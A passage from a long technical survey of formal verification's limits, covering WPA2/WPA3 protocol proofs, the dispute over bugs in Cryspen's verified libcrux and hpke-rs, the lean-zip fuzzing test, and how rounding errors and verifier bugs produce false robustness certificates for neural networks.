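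The rule about sleep mode is meant to stop a laptop from reinstalling a group key, which could let an attacker replay broadcasts to it. Cremers and colleagues neither found such an attack on the patched protocol nor proved that none exists. Their analysis also doesn't cover attackers who record a handshake and use it to guess a weak password, which WPA2's design allows.

The 2020 analysis suggests that the case is evidence against formal models that are too coarse, rather than against proof itself. It uses the same general approach as the older symbolic proofs, but its finer model reveals the attack they missed. Cremers and colleagues had the benefit of hindsight. They say their model is not tailored to the known attacks, and its seven interacting state machines do cover a great deal else, but they chose to include sleep mode and packet numbers after other people had shown that these mattered.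 However, cryptographers knew long before 2017 that repeating a packet number was dangerous, so the earlier proofs could have included that fact without anyone foreseeing this particular attack.

### WPA3: the messages and the machine

Finding flaws that nobody has already pointed out is a fairer test of more detailed models. WPA3, introduced in 2018, has a new authentication protocol, Simultaneous Authentication of Equals (SAE), which either device may start. The standard describes SAE twice, first as an exchange of messages between two devices and then as a state machine inside each device. In *What a Mesh*, Metere, Lilli and colleagues (2026) built a formal model of each description. They analysed the messages with ProVerif, assuming a Dolev–Yao attacker, and the state machine with the ASMETA toolset, which includes a model checker.

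The two models revealed different flaws. The message model showed that an attacker could block a device's messages and send them back to it, and the device would accept them as coming from its partner. The state machine does not reveal this flaw, because its states progress normally during the attack. It did show that a device could get stuck after receiving a faulty opening message, with no way for the software to clear the failed attempt. Because the standard allows only one attempt at a time for each partner, an attacker could use this fault to keep somebody off the network. The message model could not represent a device getting stuck.

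Only the second of these two is a discovery, because a 2015 specification of Dragonfly, the protocol from which SAE was developed, already included a check against the reflected-message attack. Metere and colleagues believe that somebody removed the check by mistake when the IEEE adopted the protocol in 2016. The description of the state machine included a version of the check, but that description is optional, and a programmer working from the main text would not have known to add it. Several products remained vulnerable until 2019.

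A third finding depended on both models. Devices may ask each other to use a particular password, and the message model allowed an attack that appeared to tamper with this request. The state machine blocks the attack, so it would not work. Metere and colleagues still wanted the main text corrected, because the text contradicted the state machine and the protection seemed accidental.

They found more than twenty faults, many of them ambiguities or missing instructions that led to no practical attack. The IEEE accepted 19 of their 25 proposed corrections. It agreed that the other six addressed real issues but thought those issues too unlikely to justify changing the standard.

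These are still two formal models with no theorem connecting them, and the researchers carried what they learned from one to the other by hand. In the message model, SAE's hash functions and group arithmetic are ideal, and guessing passwords offline is impossible by assumption. That model also replaces one of SAE's counters with a fresh random number, because ProVerif could not handle real counting. Metere and colleagues mention the WPA2 attack here and explain that they think the simplification is safe because SAE does not reinstall keys or derive them from counters. Leaving out a counter is the kind of choice that went wrong before, but this time the reason is published and other people can check it.

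### The standard's share of the blame

Green blames the IEEE more than the engineers who designed WPA2. The IEEE wrote the standard in private meetings, and outside researchers had trouble getting copies. A programme that gave them free copies began only six months after publication. By then, Green says, manufacturers had usually built the standard into their products. Green adds that the standard had no formal description of the handshake's state machine, so programmers had to work from fragments of pseudocode scattered through the document.

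The complaint about how the standard is written is well supported. Cremers and colleagues found state machines for the four-way handshake in the 2016 edition, but the laptop's side of the group-key exchange was only implicit. The faults in SAE show that the problem continued after WPA2. They also make it harder to blame only the analysts, since a formal model can't be more precise than the standard until somebody decides what the standard means.

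Secrecy is a less complete explanation. In 2005, He and colleagues obtained enough of the standard to analyse it, and the published protocol included the counter resets for the next twelve years. More people might have read it if access had been easier, and one of them might have noticed the problem, but those who had read it closely enough to write proofs did not.

Green recommends replacing hand-checking of protocols with machine-assisted verification, preferably tied to the program code. The 2020 analysis by Cremers and colleagues is machine-assisted, but it models the standard rather than the code. A flaw called Kr00k made some Wi-Fi chips keep encrypting and sending data after a device had disconnected. Cremers and colleagues note that this does not affect their theorems, because the chips were not doing what the standard expects.

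## Formally verified cryptographic software and the bugs found in it

Ruling out a flaw like Kr00k, in which devices depart from the standard, requires a proof about the program code itself. Researchers have produced such proofs for parts of several cryptographic libraries, which contain code that other programs use to encrypt messages, check signatures or agree on keys. People have also found bugs in these libraries, and in 2026 an auditor and a developer argued publicly about whether any of the bugs were in verified code.

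### From the specification to the processor

The company Cryspen publishes a library called libcrux in the programming language Rust. It includes ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for two computers to agree on a key. A good deal has to happen between the definition of ML-KEM and a program that runs it:

1. The US government defines ML-KEM in a standard, FIPS 203.
2. A researcher restates that definition as a formal specification in F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them.
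3. A programmer writes a fast version of ML-KEM in Rust.
4. A tool called hax translates the Rust code into F*.
5. F* checks, with the help of an automatic solver, that the translated code meets the specification.
6. An ordinary compiler turns the original Rust code into machine code.
7. A processor runs the machine code, often using special instructions that handle several numbers at once.

The machine-checked proof is the fifth step. It applies to the running program only if the researcher copied the standard correctly, hax preserved the meaning of the code, and the compiler and processor work as intended. Applications call the verified code through a wrapper that checks inputs, counts messages and handles errors. The wrapper is also outside the verification boundary unless someone has verified it.

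HACL* is an older library from the French institute Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. Its developers write most of the code in a subset of F*, prove it correct there, and use a compiler called KaRaMeL to generate C code from it. Firefox and Linux include some of this C code. This approach doesn't need a tool to translate a programmer's code into F*, but users have to trust both KaRaMeL and a C compiler.

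### Thirteen vulnerabilities in two libraries

Nadim Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two Cryspen libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptography and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026.

One of the nine bugs was in hpke-rs. As with WPA2's packet numbers, the encryption is safe only if no message number repeats under the same key. The library kept the number in a 32-bit counter, so after about 4.3 billion messages it went back to zero without warning and began to repeat. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), the code checked whether it had run out of numbers, but it compared the counter with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach. RustSec (2026), a database of security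 problems in Rust software, gives the bug a critical severity score of 9.3, although few applications would send 4.3 billion messages under one key. Another bug caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal because versions of the code for different processors used different byte orders.

The four errors in specifications and proofs are of a different kind, and one of them needs only simple arithmetic to follow. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and shortens some of them to *d* bits before sending them. To get back an approximate value, the recipient multiplies the short number by 3,329, divides by 2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programs usually round by adding half the divisor first and then discarding the remainder, so the right amount to add is half of 2^*d*. The F* specification adds 1,664 instead. That is half of 3,329, rounded down, and it is correct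 in the function that shortens the numbers, which divides by 3,329. Somebody had apparently copied it from there. If *d* is 4 and the short number is 1, the two versions give:

- **FIPS 203:** (3,329 + 8) ÷ 16 = 208, discarding the remainder
- **F* specification:** (3,329 + 1,664) ÷ 16 = 312, discarding the remainder

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen) lists five values of *d* for which it reports that the specification is wrong on every input. This is true for four of them, but when *d* is 11, the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs. The error is still real, and it had been in the file since August 2024.

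The Rust code uses the correct formula, so the error in the definition never gave a user a wrong result. But it does show that nobody had completed the proof. Because the program and the definition disagree, F* would have rejected the proof and somebody would have noticed. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that a finished proof would only have shown the program to be correct against the wrong definition. Cryspen's build settings made F* accept the relevant module without checking it, while the company's table of verification results listed that module as fully verified.

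Of the other three errors, the first was a mathematical transformation missing from the specification of ML-KEM encryption. The second was a false lemma (an intermediate step in a proof) that certain 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, fit into a single bit. The third was in the specification for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, where a function meant to multiply two numbers squared the first and ignored the second.

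Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises the five types of boundary failure into which Kobeissi sorts these findings:

1. Processor-specific instructions behave differently from the formal model of them.
2. Code that calls the verified parts leaves out a required check or mishandles an error. In one case a single malformed message crashed the whole program, because the wrapper discarded an error that the verified code had correctly returned.
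3. The specification is consistent but omits something that users need. Bitcoin, for example, requires that nobody can turn a valid signature into a second valid one.
4. The code that joins verified parts together puts them in the wrong order or uses the wrong variable.
5. The specification or the proof is wrong.

Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, AWS-LC, but thinks Amazon manages them better. Amazon says it has verified only parts of the library. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, for example, claims to verify two algorithms. Amazon also reruns the proofs automatically whenever somebody changes the code, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified for which processors.

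For ML-KEM, Amazon uses code from a project called mlkem-native. *AWS-LC deploying formally verified PQ crypto at scale* (Kostic, 2026) explains that one tool proves the C code free of memory and type errors, and in some cases correct, while another proves the hand-written assembly correct. Slides from Amazon Web Services (2026) list 191 proofs of the first kind for ML-KEM and 36 of the second, so most of the proofs establish less than correctness. The developers of mlkem-native publish a long document about the scope, assumptions and risks of their proofs. In April 2026, the ICMC conference talk *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026) used the project as a case study in what its verification approach had failed to catch.

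### The developer's position

Kobeissi's first findings, published on 5 February 2026, were all in unverified code. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist and one of the people behind HACL*, answered a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan argues that proof can remove whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so testers and reviewers can concentrate on the rest. A verified library still needs testing and review. Over a decade and several projects, Bhargavan writes, bugs have repeatedly appeared in unverified components such as wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components have had none.

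Bhargavan supports this with the record of HACL*. Its tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified F*, and the compiler comes with another 1,800 lines of C support code. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the support code, typically on platforms where the developers had not tested it. The support code is about 1.3% as long as the generated code, so it had far more bugs per line. The developers counted these bugs themselves, but Firefox and Linux engineers have also reviewed and tested the generated code.

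Bhargavan says that libcrux is still in pre-release and only partly verified, and that its documentation lists which properties have been proved for each module. Bhargavan takes responsibility for one of the bugs, which was in substitute code for a processor instruction and made the library produce different keys from the same starting data on different machines. Another bug was in an unverified wrapper. "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," Bhargavan adds, and invites anyone who finds one to report it. Cryspen makes no formal guarantee against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers a secret from, for example, how long a calculation takes, because a compiler can undo a programmer's precautions.

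Bhargavan considers it a duty to be precise about such limits, and says Cryspen had begun revising its website and documentation that week. Bhargavan also asks reviewers to be constructive and report vulnerabilities privately. The article does not mention hpke-rs, the library with the faulty counter.

### What emerged after 12 February

Symbolic Software accepted the invitation and within days published the three errors in the ML-KEM specifications and proofs. Whether they refute Bhargavan's statement depends on what counts as verified code. None of them made the Rust program compute a wrong result, so the statement holds on a narrow reading. But Bhargavan had counted specification errors among the bugs in HACL*, and by that standard libcrux now had bugs too.

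The lemma about 12-bit numbers weakens Cryspen's position more. Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. Symbolic Software found that the project's default settings skipped proofs labelled as slow, including this one, and that no automated process ever turned them on. The proof could not have passed, yet the table of results listed the file as verified. A comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F* had not fully checked it.

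Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) describes three further findings from 17 to 19 February. Two were in the ML-DSA code that verifies signatures. One check there is supposed to reject signatures containing numbers that are too large. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit should be 130,994, but the code used 262,066. Since no number in a signature can exceed 131,072, the check could never reject anything. Cryspen had proofs for 27 ML-DSA modules, mostly arithmetic and encoding, but they didn't cover the code that signs and verifies.

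The third finding was the multiplication function that squares instead. Symbolic Software concludes that F* would accept proofs built on it whether or not the code was correct, which is probably too strong. The settings hid the faulty definition from the solver, which used separate statements about the function. These were accepted without proof, but they describe multiplication correctly. The definition contradicts them, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, but a solver that has only the statements is unlikely to use the contradiction in a proof by accident.

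Cryspen fixed the two bugs in the ML-DSA code on 4 March and credited their discoverer. It also credits Kobeissi in its advisories for earlier fixes, including *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026) for libcrux and *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* for the hpke-rs counter. Cryspen's *Security Policy* commits the company to issuing an advisory for every release that fixes a bug, starting in February 2026.

Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) complains that Cryspen closed four fixes Symbolic Software had proposed, blocked its account, accused it of putting users at risk and then copied the fixes without credit. The advisories now give credit for several of them. Cryspen asks in its policy for private reports and warns that it will close public ones. Such rules are common because a public fix also reveals the bug to attackers.

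In April, Kobeissi turned to the translation step. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five small programs, written for the purpose, that compile, pass their tests and go through hax without a warning. In some, the F* version does not match the Rust. In another, it matches but omits the property that matters for security. These programs are demonstrations, not bugs in libcrux, and Kobeissi found that hax genuinely verifies simple arithmetic and fixed-length loops. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* adds that one of the gaps needs only a one-line fix, which Symbolic Software told the maintainers about beforehand, while others would require translating from a later stage of compilation, as the tool Aeneas does. Cryspen has since released *hax 0.4* (2026), which offers a new route through Aeneas to the proof language Lean, though the company does not present it as a response.

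### Bugs in other verified systems

The pattern is older than libcrux. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three research systems in which several computers cooperate to provide one service. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found the bugs by reading and testing the code, and some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

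A test of lean-zip in April 2026 used far more computing power. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress it, you get the same data back. A program that did no compression at all would also satisfy this theorem, and the theorem does not cover files that lean-zip did not create, such as a corrupt file from an attacker. Other theorems deal with the compression method itself.

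The programmer kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes removing the theorems and documentation, so that an AI agent would not know that anybody had verified the code, and then telling the agent to look for faults. The agent ran lean-zip about 106 million times in 19 hours on deliberately strange inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, and two bugs outside it:

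- The part of lean-zip that reads the headers of an archive believed whatever file size the header gave. A tiny file claiming to be enormous made the program run out of memory and crash. This part had no theorems.
- The Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, miscalculated how much memory to reserve for a very large request and reserved far too little. As in hpke-rs, a number had become too big for its place and wrapped round.

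The second bug was in every version of Lean 4, so it affected every program that depended on that part of the runtime, verified or not. It did not mean that Lean had accepted false theorems, but three months later researchers found a way to make it do so. The Lean (2026) release notes for 28 July describe a bug in the kernel, the small core that checks proofs, which let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have that bug but had another of its own. Lean's developers had fixed a different kernel bug six days earlier, which a researcher had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting either kernel bug takes deliberate effort, so they matter most to people who check proofs from sources they do not trust.

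### What the proofs eliminated

The lean-zip result is impressive, but the theorems explain only part of it. Lean, like Rust, is designed to prevent most memory errors in any program, and kirancodes did not run the same test on an unverified Lean program. In its own assessment, the agent gave the language much of the credit. A 2011 study by Yang and colleagues, which kirancodes cites, offers a better comparison. They tested C compilers on randomly generated programs. In CompCert, a partly verified compiler, they found bugs in the unverified front end and none in the verified stages that optimise code. Because the same team tested both parts of the compiler with the same tool, the difference is harder to attribute to something other than verification.

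Proof can also find bugs that tests have missed. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes one in Rust code for SHA-3, a standard hash function. A program can request SHA-3 output in instalments. In this code, if one instalment ended partway through an eight-byte block, the next could overwrite some of the bytes it had just produced. A test that requested all the output at once would not reveal the bug, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA read the output in instalments. The researchers could not complete the proof for that case, and the AI agent working on it drafted a bug report and proposed a one-line fix.

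Verification may find no vulnerabilities in code that is already good. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no new memory-safety vulnerabilities in that widely used code, though the work did find missing safety warnings, misleading comments and a shift instruction that gave wrong results. The paper takes the absence of vulnerabilities as a sign that earlier testing had worked. The proofs still add something, because they cover every input within their scope rather than only the inputs somebody tested.

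Tests of mlkem-native have been reassuring in the same limited way. *Cross checking post quantum KEM part 2* (bshastry, 2026) compared it with four other libraries about 181 million times and found no disagreements. In a separate check, libcrux produced the same bytes as mlkem-native, which fits Kobeissi's finding that the errors in libcrux's ML-KEM specification had not reached the program. *Cross checking post quantum KEM part 3* (bshastry) cautions that the total does not show how much of the code the comparisons exercised.

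Developers have left so much code unverified mainly because proofs took so much labor. Each verified component took many years of doctoral students' work, according to Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*. AI is quickly reducing the labor required. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that wrote the internal specifications and proofs for production code in 11.4 hours for $466.99. People still had to supply the statement of what each function should do and a library of mathematical facts, and the system takes both as given.

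Proofs can all succeed even when the specification that people or agents supply is wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved. The agents' version of FrodoKEM, another post-quantum method, packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest standard size but wrong for the larger ones. The specification contained the same mistake, so every proof succeeded. Tests at the smallest size also passed, and only the published test values for the larger sizes exposed the error.

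## Neural networks proved robust and then fooled

Somebody could recognise the error in FrodoKEM because FrodoKEM has a published standard. Most tasks given to neural networks have no comparable standard. Nobody can specify exactly which arrangements of pixels show a cat, so nobody can prove that a network recognises cats correctly. For image classifiers, researchers usually prove a more modest property called robustness, which means that small changes to a given image will not change the classifier's answer. Robustness is useful because attackers can often make a classifier give the wrong answer with changes too slight for a person to notice.

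### The property and how to prove it

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights. A classifier's last layer produces a score for each class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score.

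Write N for the network, x for the given image and ε for the largest change allowed. The network is robust at x if:

for every x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then class(N(x′)) = class(N(x))

The double bars stand for distance, often measured as the largest change to any single number in the image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, ε = 1/255 lets every number move up or down by one level. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. Even one level of change permits up to 3^3,072 different images, a number with 1,466 digits, which is far too many to test but can be covered by a single proof.

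The simplest proofs use intervals. Take a network with one input and one output:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose the answer is "yes" when y is positive and "no" when it is negative. At x = 1, y is 1, so the answer is "yes". To prove that it stays "yes" for every x between 0.9 and 1.1, follow the whole range through the calculation:

1. 2x − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2. These are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone.
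2. x − 1 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.1.
3. y is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and at most 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

Since y cannot reach zero, the answer cannot change. The true range of y is narrower, from 0.8 to 1.1. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.7 because it treats the two terms as unrelated, but y could be 0.7 only if x were 0.9 in the first term and 1.1 in the second. These intervals are therefore too wide to prove that y stays above 0.75, although it does. Splitting the range at x = 1 solves the problem. Below 1 the second term is zero, so y is at least 0.8, and above 1 it is at least 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The best verifiers also split hard problems into cases, and they get tighter bounds by tracking how each value depends on the input.

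A faster method uses a limit on how quickly the scores can change. In the example, y never changes more than twice as fast as x, so moving x by 0.1 changes y by at most 0.2, too little to bring it from 1 to 0. In general, the method certifies an image if the winning class leads each rival by more than L × ε, where L, called a Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which that lead can change.

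*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, acknowledges that methods of this kind "can make stupid mistakes" when their bounds are too wide, but those mistakes only leave a true property unproved. A verifier is sound if it never passes a network for which a counterexample exists, and interval arithmetic is sound as long as the arithmetic is exact.

### Arithmetic that rounds

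Computers do not calculate exactly. The usual high-precision format, double precision, keeps about sixteen significant digits. Near 10^16 it can represent only even numbers, so 10^16 + 1 rounds to 10^16, and the order of operations affects the result:

- (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0
- (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

Paulson's formal model of the recursive authentication protocol left out identities that exclusive-or obeys. Most proofs about neural networks have the opposite fault of relying on identities that computer arithmetic does not obey.

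*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign divides x by |x| + 1, and in exact arithmetic its value never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, the default in the main machine-learning libraries, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, but SoftSign of about 15.000003 is 0.93749994. The theorem that SoftSign never decreases is therefore false of the 32-bit program, even though it is true of the formula.

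Rounding also varies between computers, because different software and processors add the same numbers in different orders. Manino and colleagues point out that the standard file format for exchanging networks does not record such details, so two people can run the same file and compute slightly different functions.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker could exploit this. They used an efficient search to find inputs to a trained network that contradicted the robustness results of a complete verifier, which should settle every question correctly given enough time. They also constructed networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) notes that their counterexamples for the trained network started from synthetic inputs, and itself reports counterexamples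 to the certificates of unaltered test images.

Verifiers can also make rounding errors. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used these errors to build networks that were less robust than a complete verifier calculated. Developers can fix this by making the verifier's arithmetic more careful, but the network can still behave differently on different computers. Researchers have since built a classifier that behaves normally in some computing environments and swaps its two answers in another, which defeats even verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly.

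### A verified certifier with false certificates

The best-documented case involves the certifier described in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), which uses the Lipschitz method and has a machine-checked proof. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic never rounds. Its developers acknowledged that the proof also assumes the network doesn't round.

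The rounding might have been harmless, because the certifier usually overestimates how sensitive a network is, and that safety margin could have absorbed the error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on three networks that the certifier's developers had used, one each for classifying handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10).

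Murray quickly found 30 counterexamples for each network, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The certifier's developers had tested robustness at distances from 0.141 to 0.3. A search at those larger distances found no pairs of ordinary images that contradicted a certificate. The distances at which counterexamples occur depend on the number format. With 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found them at up to about 0.009, and some specialised chips now use 8-bit formats, which round even more coarsely.

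Murray then altered the networks so that their rounding errors became about a million times larger, while their behaviour in exact arithmetic stayed almost the same. The altered digit reader still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier passed 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard distance of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within that distance that the network classified differently, which made the certificates false. The altered clothing network had 204 false certificates, or 2.5% of those issued, and the photograph network had 370, or 7.9%. These are minimum figures, because the search could have missed some.

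Murray observes that the assumption of exact arithmetic was close enough to the truth for the original networks only because their rounding errors were tiny, which the certifier never checks. The certifier gave almost the same results for the altered networks, where the assumption was badly wrong. The attack needs somebody who can tamper with the neural network, much as Lowe's attack needed a dishonest member of the computer network. This is a realistic worry for anyone who downloads a neural network that a stranger trained.

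### Repairs and their cost

Murray's repair keeps the exact-arithmetic calculation and adds an allowance for rounding. An input is certified only if the winning class leads by more than L × ε plus a bound on how far rounding can move the scores of any input within the permitted distance. Murray proved in the theorem prover Rocq that this test is sound, assuming the usual standard for computer arithmetic and some accepted facts about matrices.

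The new certifier rejects every certificate that Murray had refuted and still takes milliseconds per image. On most networks it still certifies nearly all the images that the old certifier passed. It rejects more of them on CIFAR-10, but measuring the network at higher precision before deployment recovers most of these. ERAN's GPUPoly, an older tool that also allows for rounding, could certify almost nothing on four of the five image networks in Murray's comparison.

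Murray's repair removes the need to assume exact arithmetic, but only for plain layered networks with activation functions like ReLU that introduce no rounding of their own. It also relies on an unverified Python implementation of the verified theory to issue the certificates.

A more direct approach would be to verify the code that runs the network, rounding included. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct verdicts. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the examples, an incorrect one for 3%, and none for the rest. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Verifiers that assume exact arithmetic can handle networks with more than a million neurons, so anyone who needs a proof for a large network still has a strong reason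 to assume exact arithmetic.

### Bugs that produce false proofs

Some false proofs simply come from bugs in the verifier. These bugs are hard to notice because, if one tool returns a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, the first tool may be better than the others or it may be wrong.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, made test problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting the usual attacks on everything nearby. Verifiers normally try a quick attack before attempting a proof, so the counterexamples were useful only if strong attacks failed to find them. Strong attacks missed the counterexamples in 206 problems. Any proof of robustness for one of these problems had to be false.

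Three of the four verifiers tested returned such proofs. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29 of the 30 problems on the affected networks. NeuralSAT and the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, each did so for 10 problems when they used one of their two ways of splitting a problem into cases. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned none, although neither could handle the two transformer networks.

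α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug because they shared a library for calculating bounds. The library handled layers that average neighbouring values, and it assumed that the averaged regions never overlapped. Where they did overlap, it silently produced wrong bounds. The library's developers have fixed this. When FDR and the NRL Protocol Analyzer agreed about Lowe's repaired protocol, their agreement was reassuring because the tools worked in different ways. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could agree on a false result because they used the same code.

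The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers since 2020. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), that year's version of the SoundnessBench problems contained only false properties, so any proof probably resulted from a bug. The 2026 version also included true properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN on this set and eight from NeuralSAT. Some wrong answers in the competition are invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs. The overall runner-up, Vibecheck, which researchers built in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, had no wrong answers on any of the competition's problems.

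False proofs are still hard to detect. In 2026, a verifier called ACT came tenth overall in the competition but returned proofs for all 200 problems about small transformers that classify images, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved only 123. ACT's result may be a real advance, but the people who set these problems had first removed the ones for which they could easily find a counterexample, so the competition had little chance of catching a false proof. In 2023, Marabou also reported proofs for every problem in the transformer set, and its results later turned out to be unsound.

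The competition's judges also have to deal with rounding. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance when checking a counterexample, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must exactly satisfy the stated conditions when the judges run it on a fixed version of the software. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the judges do not count the result against a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on the software they chose.

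They hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. This would protect users from bugs in verifiers, since they would have to trust only the checker. It would not protect them from the effects of rounding in the network unless the proof also covered it.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in its main track, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them by finding either a proof or a counterexample. Its results on five sets of problems show that size is only part of the difficulty:

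| Task | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences sent to a chatbot | about 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | about 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying images into 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying images with VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

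α,β-CROWN solved every problem about VGGNet-16, by far the largest network in the table, though some of those problems allow a change to only a single pixel. It failed on more than a third of the problems about the small transformers, even though these have about a two-thousandth as many parameters as VGGNet-16 and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. This matters because language models are usually transformers.

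Murray mentions recent work that applied the Lipschitz method to networks with billions of parameters, so VGGNet-16's 138 million is not a firm limit. Leading AI systems are still much larger than anything in the competition. Their developers generally do not publish parameter counts, but GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16.

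For language models, researchers have so far proved much narrower statements. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified bounds on attention in the first two of the twelve layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Attention determines how much each word influences the processing of the others. In the second layer, the new method certified 47.9% of one type of query when the inputs changed very slightly, while an established method certified 0.2%. This is rapid progress, but a bound on attention in an early layer does not limit what the model finally writes.

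*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the main exact methods as still limited to small networks, but predicts that people will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Even with faster tools, people would still have to choose which properties to verify.

### What robustness leaves out

A network that answered "cat" to every image would satisfy the robustness formula. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved it robust. Networks trained for stronger guarantees have so far been considerably less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for some of the best networks trained to be provably robust. One CIFAR-10 network classifies 83.54% of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy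 of 66.04% when each number in the image may change by two brightness levels. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of eight levels, the figures are 57.19% and 35.49%.

Each of these proofs also covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so every new image requires a new proof. The Lipschitz method can produce one in milliseconds, but slower verifiers may not finish in time.

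The neighbourhoods are also small. One set of problems in the competition is meant to represent a robot whose camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the set's 100 properties, but any real robot's camera will move further than in these examples. An attacker can also make larger changes, such as rotating the picture, covering part of it or using a different one.

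Some networks have specifications directly about safety. The collision-avoidance networks in the table take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and recommend a turn. Because the inputs are few and each has a physical meaning, engineers can state what the network should recommend across whole regions of possible encounters. Verifiers can prove or refute these statements, and they refuted 47 of the 186. Specifications like these are much closer to what a safety case needs than robustness around a photograph.

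Nobody has a comparable specification for language. Changing every pixel of an image by one brightness level almost never changes what the picture shows, but adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while replacing every word may preserve it. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, researchers still lack an adequate mathematical description of which changes to a text preserve its meaning. Without one, they cannot say precisely which other texts should get the same answer.

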